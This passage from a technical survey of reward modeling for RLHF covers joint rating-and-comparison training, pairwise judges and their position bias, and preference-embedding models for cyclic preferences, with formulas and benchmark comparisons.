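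Comparisons across prompts could also give the scores a shared zero point, as ratings do. But a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice. The experiments don't measure how noisy such judgments would be, because they use a simulated annotator, which can compare any two numbers.

### Training on both kinds of label at once

Wang and colleagues used ratings and comparisons one after the other, but a model can also learn from both at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear heads on one backbone. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The other predicts ratings for several attributes. Training minimizes the sum of their losses:

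$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) + \sum_i (a_i - l_i)^2,$$

where aᵢ is the predicted rating for attribute i and lᵢ is the real one. The comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets. Both heads read the same hidden state, so the backbone runs only once per response, and developers can use either head's score or an average of the two.

Zhang and colleagues prove that joint training should reduce the error of both heads, because each kind of label adds information about the shared backbone. The proof assumes that one set of weights can fit both kinds of label and that the attributes tend to rise with overall preference. The second assumption may fail for verbosity, for example.

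The largest reported gains from joint training come with extra data. A 7B Mistral model was trained jointly on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings. Its comparison head scored 77.8% on RewardBench, against 68.5% for a model trained on the comparisons alone, and its rating head scored 79.9%, against 66.0% for one trained on the ratings alone. Each baseline was trained on only part of the data, so these figures don't separate the benefit of joint training from the benefit of more labels.

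A smaller experiment used the same data for ratings and comparisons by converting the ratings into comparisons, then trained a 3B Llama model on both together. This raised the rating head's accuracy from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. However, both baselines were close to chance. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where the 70B regression model was already good, pairs derived from ratings added nothing.

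Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that joint training makes a scorer harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts. In one test, they trained scorers based on Gemma 2B on a Skywork dataset of 80,000 comparisons. The joint model also learned from HelpSteer2 ratings, but only for responses already in the Skywork data, so it had more labels but no additional text. They then optimized a policy on prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, and judged the results with a separate 7B reward model trained on that dataset.

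With the joint scorer, the judge's scores kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n, up to n = 405. It outperformed the comparison-only scorer and GRM, a method that adds a text-generation loss to reward-model training. Averaging separate rating and comparison models worked less well than the joint scorer, and in best-of-n it was worse than the comparison model alone, so the shared backbone seems to matter. With Mistral 7B, the comparison-only scorer showed no clear sign of being exploited, but the joint scorer still produced better results.

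Training a policy against the comparison-only scorer made its responses more complex and verbose but lowered their predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against the joint scorer raised all five ratings. The joint model's own rating head produced these ratings, so this comparison favors the joint scorer. The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original policy, which made them a harsher test of the scorers than usual.

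GPT-4o, a different judge, gave a similar result on familiar prompts. It compared responses from policies trained against the two kinds of scorer, and preferred the joint scorer's policy 75.7% of the time and the comparison-only scorer's 23.8%. Both scorers trained on 40,000 comparisons, and the joint scorer also trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. With 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback's ratings, the joint scorer's policy still won 71.3% of the time.

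## How does a model judge two responses together?

All the scorers described so far score one response at a time, whether they are trained on ratings or comparisons. A joint pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs the probability that one response is better than the other. This lets it compare the two texts directly, but its output can also depend on which response comes first.

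### From two texts to one probability

The developer joins the prompt, the first response and the second response into one sequence, with a label before each part, and the backbone processes it in one pass. In an encoder, the tokens of each response can attend to those of the other. In a decoder, tokens can't attend to later ones, so only the second response's hidden states can reflect the other response.

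The verdict can come from a new classification head, which is like a scalar head except that its output becomes a probability. Developers can also keep the language model's own output layer and train the model to answer with a single token. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, train theirs to answer "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The output layer gives every token a logit, a number that the model then converts into a probability. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two answers, and ℓ_A and ℓ_B are their logits, the predicted preference is

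$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B).$$

Suppose ℓ_A is 2.0 and ℓ_B is 0.6. The difference is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}),$$

which is 0.22 if the labeler chose the first response and 1.62 if the labeler chose the second.

The formula looks like the Bradley-Terry model, but ℓ_A comes from a hidden state that reflects both responses. Replacing the second response changes ℓ_A, so ℓ_A isn't a score for the first response alone.

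### Why the verdicts may not form a ranking

With a scorer, the three score differences around a cycle of responses always add up to zero. A joint model doesn't have this constraint because it compares A with B, B with C and C with A in separate passes, and the loss has a separate term for each comparison. For Condorcet's three annotators, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of two thirds for each preference. The log-odds then add up to 2.08, and the model reproduces the cycle exactly.

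The same freedom allows mistakes, because a model that is unsure about some pairs can give verdicts that form a cycle even when people's preferences have a clear order. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) picks the best of n responses using a joint model that answers "1" or "2". The procedure shuffles the responses, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next response in the list. If three responses form a cycle, the last one in the list always wins, so the shuffle decides the result.

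### Four joint models

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced PairRanker, better known as PairRM, a joint model built to choose among 11 chatbots' answers to the same instruction. Its backbone is DeBERTa, an encoder with 400 million parameters. Special markers precede the prompt and each answer, and the model uses each marker's hidden state as the vector for the text that follows it. A small network computes a score for each answer from the prompt's vector and that answer's vector. The first score minus the second is the model's confidence that the first answer is better. Each score applies only to that pair, because the two answers attend to each other in the encoder.

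PairRM's training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches a reference, rather than from people. Jiang and colleagues compared PairRM's rankings with rankings by ChatGPT, which was also given the reference answers. The correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.41 and 0.40 for two trained rankers that score each answer alone. Those rankers also had different training losses, so reading the answers together may explain only part of the gap.

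In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used the 11-billion-parameter T5, an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads a Reddit post and two summaries, and the decoder writes "A" or "B". After training on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, the model agreed with people on 73.2% of held-out pairs. A second T5 of the same size, which read one summary at a time, reached 71.3%. This second model was a classifier of winners and losers, like those of Sun and colleagues, rather than a Bradley-Terry scorer. Zhao and colleagues trained it to answer "Good" for chosen summaries and "Bad" for rejected ones, and used the probability of "Good" as the score.

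Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a closer comparison on the same kind of data. They prompted the model to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2, then applied σ to the logit of one arbitrarily chosen token. The choice of token hardly matters, since training adjusts whichever logit they pick. They also trained a Bradley-Terry scorer, whose score also comes from a single logit, at the same size (3 billion parameters) and on the same 92,820 comparisons. The joint model reached about 78% accuracy and the scorer about 76%. Both figures are the highest points of curves measured on the test set, so they are probably a little too high. A joint model with 11 billion parameters was only slightly better than the one with 3 billion.

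### The comparison in RLHF Workflow

Dong and colleagues built the fourth model from the 8B Llama 3 chat model and compared it with a Bradley-Terry scorer on RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B as a judge, without training | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Bradley-Terry scorer | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Joint pairwise model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

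The joint model averages 87.1 and the scorer averages 84.7. Nearly all of that gap comes from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. In the other categories, which have only a few hundred pairs each, the models are within two points of each other.

The scorer and the joint model had the same backbone and mixture of training data, and both trained for one pass. They differed in learning rate, batch size and output. The scorer had to learn a new head from scratch, while the joint model used its pretrained output layer. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of reading both responses from the benefit of answering in words. Munos and colleagues' comparison is better controlled in this respect, and its gap is only about two points, though a joint model has less to compare in summaries than in proofs and programs.

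### Joint models since 2025

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint model from ByteDance that answers "yes" or "no" to whether one response is better than the other. The developers can add a special judging rule to the prompt, but they normally leave that space empty. They trained this model and an ordinary scorer, then tested both on an internal dataset that resembles the training data and an external one with unfamiliar prompts. The joint model judged every pair in both orders.

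| Test data | Joint, one order | Joint, other order | Joint, average of both | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 70.9 |

The joint model does clearly better on familiar data. On unfamiliar prompts, it scores 3.5 points higher with the responses in one order and slightly lower with them in the other. The two designs perform about equally on RewardBench, which Xu and colleagues consider a relatively simple test.

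Other developers have extended joint reading to videos and to more than two responses. *AesRM* (2026) compares pairs of videos for their visual appeal. *You Only Judge Once* puts any number of responses in one sequence, divided by separators, and scores them all in a single pass. Because its backbone is a decoder, the model can compare each response only with the ones before it, so it scores the first without reference to any other.

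Many recent models that read two responses together are generative. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes exactly two responses and writes out its reasoning before choosing one. The judge in *PairJudge RM* (Liu, 2025) does the same with mathematical solutions. Their accuracy reflects both the written reasoning and the joint input, so it is weak evidence about the effect of joint reading alone.

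### What a direct comparison can gain

Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical except that the fourth line has 7 × 8 = 56 in one and 7 × 8 = 54 in the other. A scorer reading the second solution alone has to find the error among dozens of lines. In a joint model, the token "54" can attend to the matching place in the other solution, locating the disagreement, so the model only has to determine which number is right. Jiang and colleagues make a similar argument about short answers, which may differ by a few words and still vary greatly in how helpful or harmful they are.

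*OpenDeepThink* (2026) measured how much comparing two programs helps a language-model judge, using 500 pairs. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, according to hidden tests. When the judge saw both programs, it picked the correct one 86.2% of the time. When it assessed each program alone, both verdicts were right in only 59.2% of pairs, mainly because it accepted 37.8% of the incorrect programs.

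These figures exaggerate the gain because they count a tie, where the judge accepts both programs, as a wrong ranking. With ties broken at random, the separate verdicts would rank about 79% of the pairs correctly. The remaining gap of seven points is substantial, though a reward model with a continuous score might rank many of the tied pairs correctly.

Another advantage, according to Munos and colleagues, is that with unlimited data, the best joint model predicts the share of people who prefer one response to the other, regardless of which other pairs are in the dataset. Bradley-Terry scores do depend on the other pairs when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. So if developers collect new comparisons from an improved policy, they could in principle keep training the same joint model, whereas the correct scores for a scorer may have changed. In practice, a joint model's predictions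 also depend on its data, because it will be less accurate on kinds of pairs it has rarely seen.

### Why the task may be harder

A joint model could learn to score each response internally and subtract the scores, so it can represent anything that a Bradley-Terry scorer can. But it has to learn this from examples, whereas the scorer's formula guarantees that its rankings are consistent and that swapping the responses reverses the verdict. Each comparison also helps a scorer learn how to score a response against any other, while a joint model may learn only how that pair compares. The joint model must also distinguish the two responses within an input about twice as long.

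Which design is more accurate may therefore depend on the amount of training data. Zhao, Munos, Xu and their colleagues trained joint models on about 64,000, 93,000 and 262,000 comparisons, respectively, and all three were more accurate on the main test data than the scorers they were tested against. The label-only joint model in HelpSteer2-Preference, trained on fewer than 7,000 comparisons, did worse than every scorer. It was furthest behind on reasoning, where Dong and colleagues' joint model gained the most. This pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differ in backbone, test data and baseline.

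Xu and colleagues argue that judging two responses together is easier than scoring each separately, because a relative judgment doesn't require calibrated absolute scores. This is a weak objection to Bradley-Terry scorers, because their training doesn't require such scores either.

### Why the order matters

If p(A, B) is the model's probability that A wins when A comes first, and p(B, A) is its probability that B wins when B comes first, the two should add up to 1. Munos and colleagues assume this property, called antisymmetry, in their theory, but an ordinary transformer doesn't guarantee it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The model encodes each token's position, so the same response produces different vectors in the first and second places. In a decoder, only the second response can attend to the other one. A pretrained model may also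 be more likely to write "A" than "B", or "yes" than "no".

The resulting position bias can be large, and its direction varies. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect formal proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in writing such proofs, was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% and 69.7% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o preferred the second proof. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first of two responses 60% of the time, while the paper's own generative reward model initially favored the second.

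A simple measure of position bias is the share of pairs for which the model's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. It is 0% for a consistent model, 50% for one that chooses at random and 100% for one that always picks the first response. In *LCES* (2025), which grades essays by comparing them in pairs, a 7B Mistral model changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs from one dataset. In tests by AesRM's developers, UniRM, an earlier reward model, reversed its preference on 29.9% of video pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

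According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, language-model judges are most biased when the two responses are close in quality. This is a problem for joint models because direct comparison should help most with those same pairs.

### Shuffling the training data

If the better response came first in most of the training examples, the model could learn to favor whichever response comes first. Jiang, Dong and their colleagues prevent this by randomizing the order, so that favoring one position doesn't lower the loss overall. But each example still appears in only one order, and the loss doesn't require the model's judgments in the two orders to agree. Zhang and colleagues describe the outputs of models trained this way as still highly asymmetric.

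Xu and colleagues go further. They put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and add a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{penalty} = \big(p(A, B) - (1 - p(B, A))\big)^2.$$

Suppose the model gives A an 80% chance when A comes first, and gives B a 55% chance when B comes first. A's chance is then 45% in the second order, so the penalty is (0.80 − 0.45)², or about 0.12. The developers multiply the penalty by 0.1 before adding it to the loss, because they want to keep some difference between the positions. The penalty's effect is therefore weak, and a gap of 3.9 points between the two orders remained on unfamiliar prompts.

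A model can be equally accurate in both orders and still change its verdict on some pairs when the responses are swapped. On familiar data, the ByteDance model was right 68.3% of the time in one order and 68.4% in the other, but averaging its two judgments of each pair raised its accuracy to 69.5%. Averaging could not have helped if the verdicts had always agreed.

Randomizing the response order during training seems to help generative models too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested existing models with the responses in their original order and then reversed. On one instruction-following test, RRM-7B, a reasoning reward model, was 75.8% accurate in one order and 29.6% in the other. The paper's own judge, which was trained with randomized orders, stayed stable. Its training also differed in other ways, so randomization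 may not be the only reason.

### Averaging both orders

Developers can also run the model twice, once in each order, and average A's chances:

$$\bar P(A \succ B) = \tfrac12\big[p(A, B) + 1 - p(B, A)\big].$$

In the example above, this gives (0.80 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.625 for A. The same calculation for B gives (0.55 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.375. The two results always add up to 1, because swapping A and B in the formula changes a result of p to 1 − p. If the two responses are identical, the average is exactly 0.5, however biased the model is. PairRM does much the same with confidence values instead of probabilities.

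The gains in accuracy are modest. On unfamiliar prompts, averaging the ByteDance model's results over both orders was no more accurate than using the better order alone. On RewardBench, the average reached 91.0%, compared with 89.5% and 90.2% for the single orders. The correction for order in *LCES* helped most where the bias was worst. It raised the Mistral model's agreement with human grades from 0.510 to 0.536 on the dataset where half of its verdicts had changed with the order, but slightly lowered agreement for GPT-4o-mini.

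Averaging can't supply information that the model lacks. DeepSeek-Prover's accuracy across both orders is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss, because its verdicts depended almost entirely on position and removing that influence leaves little signal. Averaging also makes verdicts consistent only within each pair, so three averaged verdicts can still form a cycle. Every comparison requires two passes instead of one.

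### Building antisymmetry into the architecture

Sorting the two responses alphabetically before any joint model reads them would keep the order in which the user supplied them from affecting the verdict. But the model's position bias would remain, and it would favor responses that begin with certain letters. A better architecture has to treat the two positions identically.

The simplest way to compare two responses is to process each separately and combine the results with an antisymmetric formula. Subtracting two scores does this, as does the vector operation that Zhang and colleagues use. Neither lets the responses attend to each other. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) describes the same trade-off for models that choose among several listed options. An ordinary decoder can compare the options token by token, but their order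 affects its output. Encoding each option separately removes that effect entirely but also prevents token-by-token comparison. The paper proposes keeping all the options in one input and blocking attention between them.

*DeciForm* (2026) shows that this blocking requires every option to have the same starting position and must apply at every layer. In an encoder, if the shared prompt could attend to the options, information about one option would enter the prompt's hidden states and reach the others at the next layer. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but hardware rounds results, and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculations, so the system also has to process the options in a fixed order.

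Blocking attention between responses makes a model symmetric but removes the main reason for reading them together. An encoder could also be symmetric if it numbered both responses from the same starting position and let each attend to the other under the same rule. Swapping the responses would then only swap their hidden states, so the difference between two scores computed from those states would change sign but not size. *Set-LLM* (2025) presents a decoder whose output doesn't depend on the order of a set of inputs, and reports no loss of accuracy or speed. It was motivated by multiple-choice questions as well as by biased judges, so a trained reward model with this architecture would be a more direct test.

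## Can a model represent cyclic preferences while reading each response only once?

A preference embedding model can represent cyclic preferences while reading each response only once. It reads each response alone and outputs a short vector, and a fixed formula turns any two vectors into a preference probability. A scorer also reads each response once but can't represent cyclic preferences. A joint pairwise model can represent them, but it has to read both responses again for every comparison. Comparing 16 responses with one another takes 16 backbone passes with a preference embedding model, whereas a joint model needs at least one pass for each of the 120 pairs. As with a scorer, the embedding model's hidden states for one response can't depend on the other response.

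The main example is the General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*.

### From two vectors to a preference

In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that a person prefers A are

$$s(A \succ B) = \lambda\,(a_1b_2 - a_2b_1), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A \succ B)\big),$$

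where λ is a positive scale. Swapping A and B changes the sign of s but not its size, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The order of the responses can't affect the verdict, and a response compared with itself gets exactly 50%.

If both vectors have length 1, the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counterclockwise. A therefore beats B whenever B lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A. Because directions lie on a circle, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, which is impossible when responses are ranked by scores on a line.

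To represent Condorcet's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two to one, let the vectors point 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). The expression in brackets is then

- for A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- for B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- for C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

With a scale of 0.80, each step of the cycle has log-odds of 0.693, or log 2, which is a probability of two thirds.

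Longer vectors work the same way. The model groups the coordinates into k pairs, applies the formula to each pair and adds up the results:

$$s(A \succ B) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{2l-1}b_{2l} - a_{2l}b_{2l-1}\big).$$

An embedding head replaces the scalar head. It computes the vector from the final hidden state and rescales it to length 1. A second small component, the scale gate, reads only the prompt x and outputs one scale for each pair of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs might capture qualities such as helpfulness or creativity, which the gate could weight to suit the prompt, but they don't test this. The model is trained on ordinary comparisons with the same loss as a joint model. During training, Zhang and colleagues divide s by 0.1, so in their model a scale of 0.08 would be enough for Condorcet's cycle.

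The paper defines the score as ⟨Rv_A, v_B⟩, where R is an antisymmetric operator, a matrix that rotates every pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. This definition agrees with the formulas above. When the paper adds the scales, however, it applies R to B's vector instead of A's, which reverses the sign. Either convention works, because training would learn mirror-image vectors, but a program that trained with one and ranked with the other would reverse every verdict.

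### What the vectors can represent

Bradley-Terry scores are a special case. If each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its score, and the scale is 1, the formula becomes r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), the difference between the scores. If two-coordinate vectors are rescaled to length 1, the model can't match this form exactly. It can come very close by keeping all the vectors within a narrow angle and using a large scale, because the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle.

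Vectors can also fit preferences that contain no cycle but don't match any set of scores. Suppose again that 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. An embedding can put B 78.3 degrees counterclockwise from A, and C another 78.3 degrees beyond B. With a scale of 1.02, the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B and for B over C, but only 0.41 for A over C, because the sine decreases beyond 90 degrees. These log-odds match the three percentages.

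Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, vectors can reproduce any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for a finite set of responses. Their construction gives each of K responses its own pair of coordinates. In the pair belonging to response j, the vector for any other response i contains half of i's log-odds of beating j, followed by a 0. The vector for j itself contains a 0 followed by a 1. When the formula compares i with j, only the pairs belonging to i and j contribute. Each adds half of i's log-odds of beating j, so the sum equals the full log-odds. They also prove that K coordinates are enough when K is even.

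The theorem shows that the method can represent any pattern of preferences, but not that a short vector is enough for the practically unlimited number of responses a policy could write. For ten responses, even the more compact version stores 100 numbers to reproduce 45 probabilities. The researchers trained models whose vectors had between two and eight coordinates.

### Earlier work on games

The formula comes from research on matches between players. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, describe an earlier model by Chen and Joachims in which each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defense. A's advantage over B is

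$$A_{\text{blade}} \cdot B_{\text{chest}} - B_{\text{blade}} \cdot A_{\text{chest}}.$$

This is the General Preference Model's formula without the scales if the blade vector holds the first coordinate of every pair and the chest vector holds the second. The blade-chest model learned a separate pair of vectors for each player from match records. The General Preference Model computes its vectors from text, the same change that turned the Bradley-Terry model from a tournament rating into a reward model. Duan and colleagues also added a separate term for each player's own strength, and a reward model used the same idea nine years later.

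Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is similar to results by Balduzzi and colleagues, who studied competition between game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues also showed how to separate a game into a part that follows a ranking and a part that is purely cyclic.

### Why did accuracy on RewardBench rise?

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry scorers and embedding models on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons from Skywork. On RewardBench, a 2B Gemma model averaged 74.85% as a Bradley-Terry scorer and 82.29% with the best embedding. An 8B Llama model averaged 90.56% and 91.90%, respectively.

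The ability to represent cycles can't explain these gains. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, but each RewardBench comparison has only two, so scores could in principle rank every pair correctly.

The researchers' tests suggest another cause. They trained 2B embedding models with two, four, six and eight coordinates, with and without the scale gate, and with and without rescaling to length 1. All 16 versions scored between 80.2% and 82.3%. The improvement over the scorer's 74.85% therefore probably comes from something all 16 share and the scorer lacks. One candidate is the division by 0.1, which the paper lists only among the embedding model's settings.

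A later comparison fits this explanation. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both designs on the same backbones and applied the division by 0.1 to the scorer too. Their 2B scorer reached 79.76%, and 81.6% in the Chat category, where the original scorer reached 67.3%. The table gives the best embedding in each test.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Scorer, original test | Embedding, original test | Scorer, retest | Embedding, retest |
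|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| RewardBench | 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 2B | – | – | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 8B | – | – | 70.1 | 70.1 |

With the stronger baseline, the 2B embedding's advantage on RewardBench shrinks from 7.4 to 1.2 points. On RewardBench 2, the 8B models are tied. That benchmark has more responses per prompt, but its labels contain no cycles either, because they only separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

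### Learning artificial cycles

To test cyclic preferences directly, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes from one pair to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. This gave four datasets with 216 to 363 examples each. They then trained models on these pairs without indicating which criterion applied.

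The embedding model was 100% accurate on all four datasets, and the scorer reached 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets either one or two of the three pairs right, so no scorer can exceed 66.7% if all the pairs count equally. The paper likens the scorer's results to random guessing, but only the 50.0% result is no better than guessing. The other three are only four or five points below the maximum. An accuracy of 62.4% means that the scorer gave about 87% of the cycles one of the best available rankings.

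The embedding's perfect accuracy shows that training can find vectors that fit a cycle. It is weak evidence of how well the model handles new prompts, because the model trained for 50 passes and was tested on comparisons from the same dataset, although the paper describes them as different pairs. The researchers also created these cycles by switching criteria, and it's unclear how many cycles ordinary comparisons contain.

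### Separating the ranking from the cycles

An embedding with two coordinates cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. A response beats only those whose vectors lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own, but the vectors of a cycle go all the way around the circle. In the Condorcet example, no vector beats all three responses.

A second pair of coordinates solves this problem. A, B and C all have (0, 1) as their second pair, while the best response, D, has (0, 0) as its first pair and (1, 0) as its second. The second pair makes D beat each of the others and doesn't affect the cycle among them.

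Huang and colleagues instead add a scalar score to the embedding. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model computes

$$s(A \succ B) = \underbrace{r(A) - r(B)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{c(A, B)}_{\text{cyclic part}},$$

where c(A, B) is the General Preference Model's formula. One backbone feeds a scalar head, an embedding head and a scale gate, so the model still reads each response only once. Because the vectors have length 1, the cyclic part stays within limits set by the scales, and a large enough difference in scores can always outweigh it.

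The idea rests on Balduzzi and colleagues' result that such preferences can be split in exactly one way into score differences and a cyclic part. A response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, including itself. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences from the log-odds, and it averages to zero for every response.

In the example with 73%, 73% and 60%, the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. A's average is (0 + 1.0 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.47, B's is 0 and C's is −0.47. With these averages as scores, the predicted log-odds are 0.47 for A over B, 0.47 for B over C and 0.94 for A over C. Subtracting these predictions from the actual log-odds leaves the cyclic part, which is 0.53 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. Preferences can therefore have a large cyclic part even when the majorities all agree with one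 ranking.

The trained model doesn't separate the two parts this cleanly. The embedding is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. In a trained 2B model with two embedding coordinates, each vector had length 1 and their average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the embedding may therefore still encode some of the ranking.

They also claim, but don't prove, that no embedding of fixed size is guaranteed to be able to represent a response that beats every member of an arbitrary cycle. Their proof gives the members of the cycle the same directions in every pair of coordinates, which leaves no pair free for the dominant response. But the same cycle needs only one pair, as their own example with four coordinates shows. A score is also equivalent to another pair of coordinates, (r, 1), so an embedding with more coordinates and no length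 restriction could represent anything that the split model can. The practical advantage of a separate score is that the model doesn't have to learn a ranking direction on its own.

Their experiment with artificial data supports this more modest argument. They took cycles of three responses from UltraFeedback and added a fourth response that beat all of them. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the level a model reaches if it identifies the best response but still guesses within the cycle. It then rose toward 100% as the models learned the cycle. The split models finished the first stage sooner than an embedding with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. An embedding with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

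On the ordinary benchmarks, the better of two split models beat the retrained scorer every time, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. It scored 82.2% on RewardBench with the 2B backbone and 92.0% with the 8B backbone, and 57.6% and 71.0% on RewardBench 2. Cycles can't explain these gains either, and the smallest are hard to tell from chance. For example, removing the scale gate or the length restriction from the larger 8B split model raised its RewardBench 2 average by 0.4 or 0.6 points, although Huang and colleagues had expected both features to help.

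The paper emphasizes the Ties category, where prompts have several correct answers. The 8B split model scored 74.5% in this category, and the scorer scored 73.5%. All scores in the category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is one prompt.

### What happened to policies trained on these models?

Zhang and colleagues used their scorers and embedding models to train an 8B Llama 3 chat model. In each of three rounds, the chat model wrote several responses to every prompt, and training made the responses that did best against the others more likely. They used two algorithms, SPPO, which measures a response's success by its average probability of winning, and their own method, GPO, which uses the average log-odds of winning.

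They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a policy's answers against its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. Each cell below gives two results from after the third round, the first with a scorer and the second with an embedding model.

| Reward model and algorithm | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
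|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

The embedding raised the raw win rate in all four comparisons but lowered the length-controlled rate in all four and made responses 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that embeddings may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. A simpler explanation is that the policies won more often because their responses were longer. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy trained with GPO on the 8B embedding scored 7.54 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for the same method with a scorer and 8.03 for the original chat model.

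They also tried a version of GPO that adjusts for length. After one round, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the policy trained with the embedding won 48.3% of the time and the policy trained with the scorer won 43.4%. Their length-controlled win rates were nearly identical, at 45.6% and 45.5%.

When Huang and colleagues repeated the SPPO training with their own models, the embedding's final length-controlled win rate was slightly higher than the scorer's, at 40.3% against 40.1% with the 2B reward models and 41.1% against 40.6% with the 8B ones. The responses were only 2% to 6% longer. But the scorer's MT-Bench scores were again higher, by about 0.4 points at both sizes.

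With the same algorithm, the split model reached a length-controlled rate of 43.0% at 2B and 40.6% at 8B, so it clearly beat the scorer only at the smaller size. Huang and colleagues got their best results, 44.8% and 41.9%, from a schedule that changes the weights of the two parts in each round t:

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\,s_{\text{transitive}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\,s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

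The transitive and cyclic parts have weights of 2 and 0 in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 by the third and last round. The most successful training therefore relied mostly on the ordinary score. Reversing the schedule so that the cyclic part dominated gave 38.7% with the 8B model, less than the plain scorer achieved. These results are a good reason to keep a scalar score in the model, but weak evidence that information about cycles improves a policy.

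### The data cost of flexibility

A more flexible model may need more data when people's preferences fit a single score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a simple calculation. Annotators cast n votes on every pair of K responses to one prompt. The true probability that a person prefers A to B is ½ + r(A) − r(B), where r is a response's score. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that the probability is linear in the score difference.

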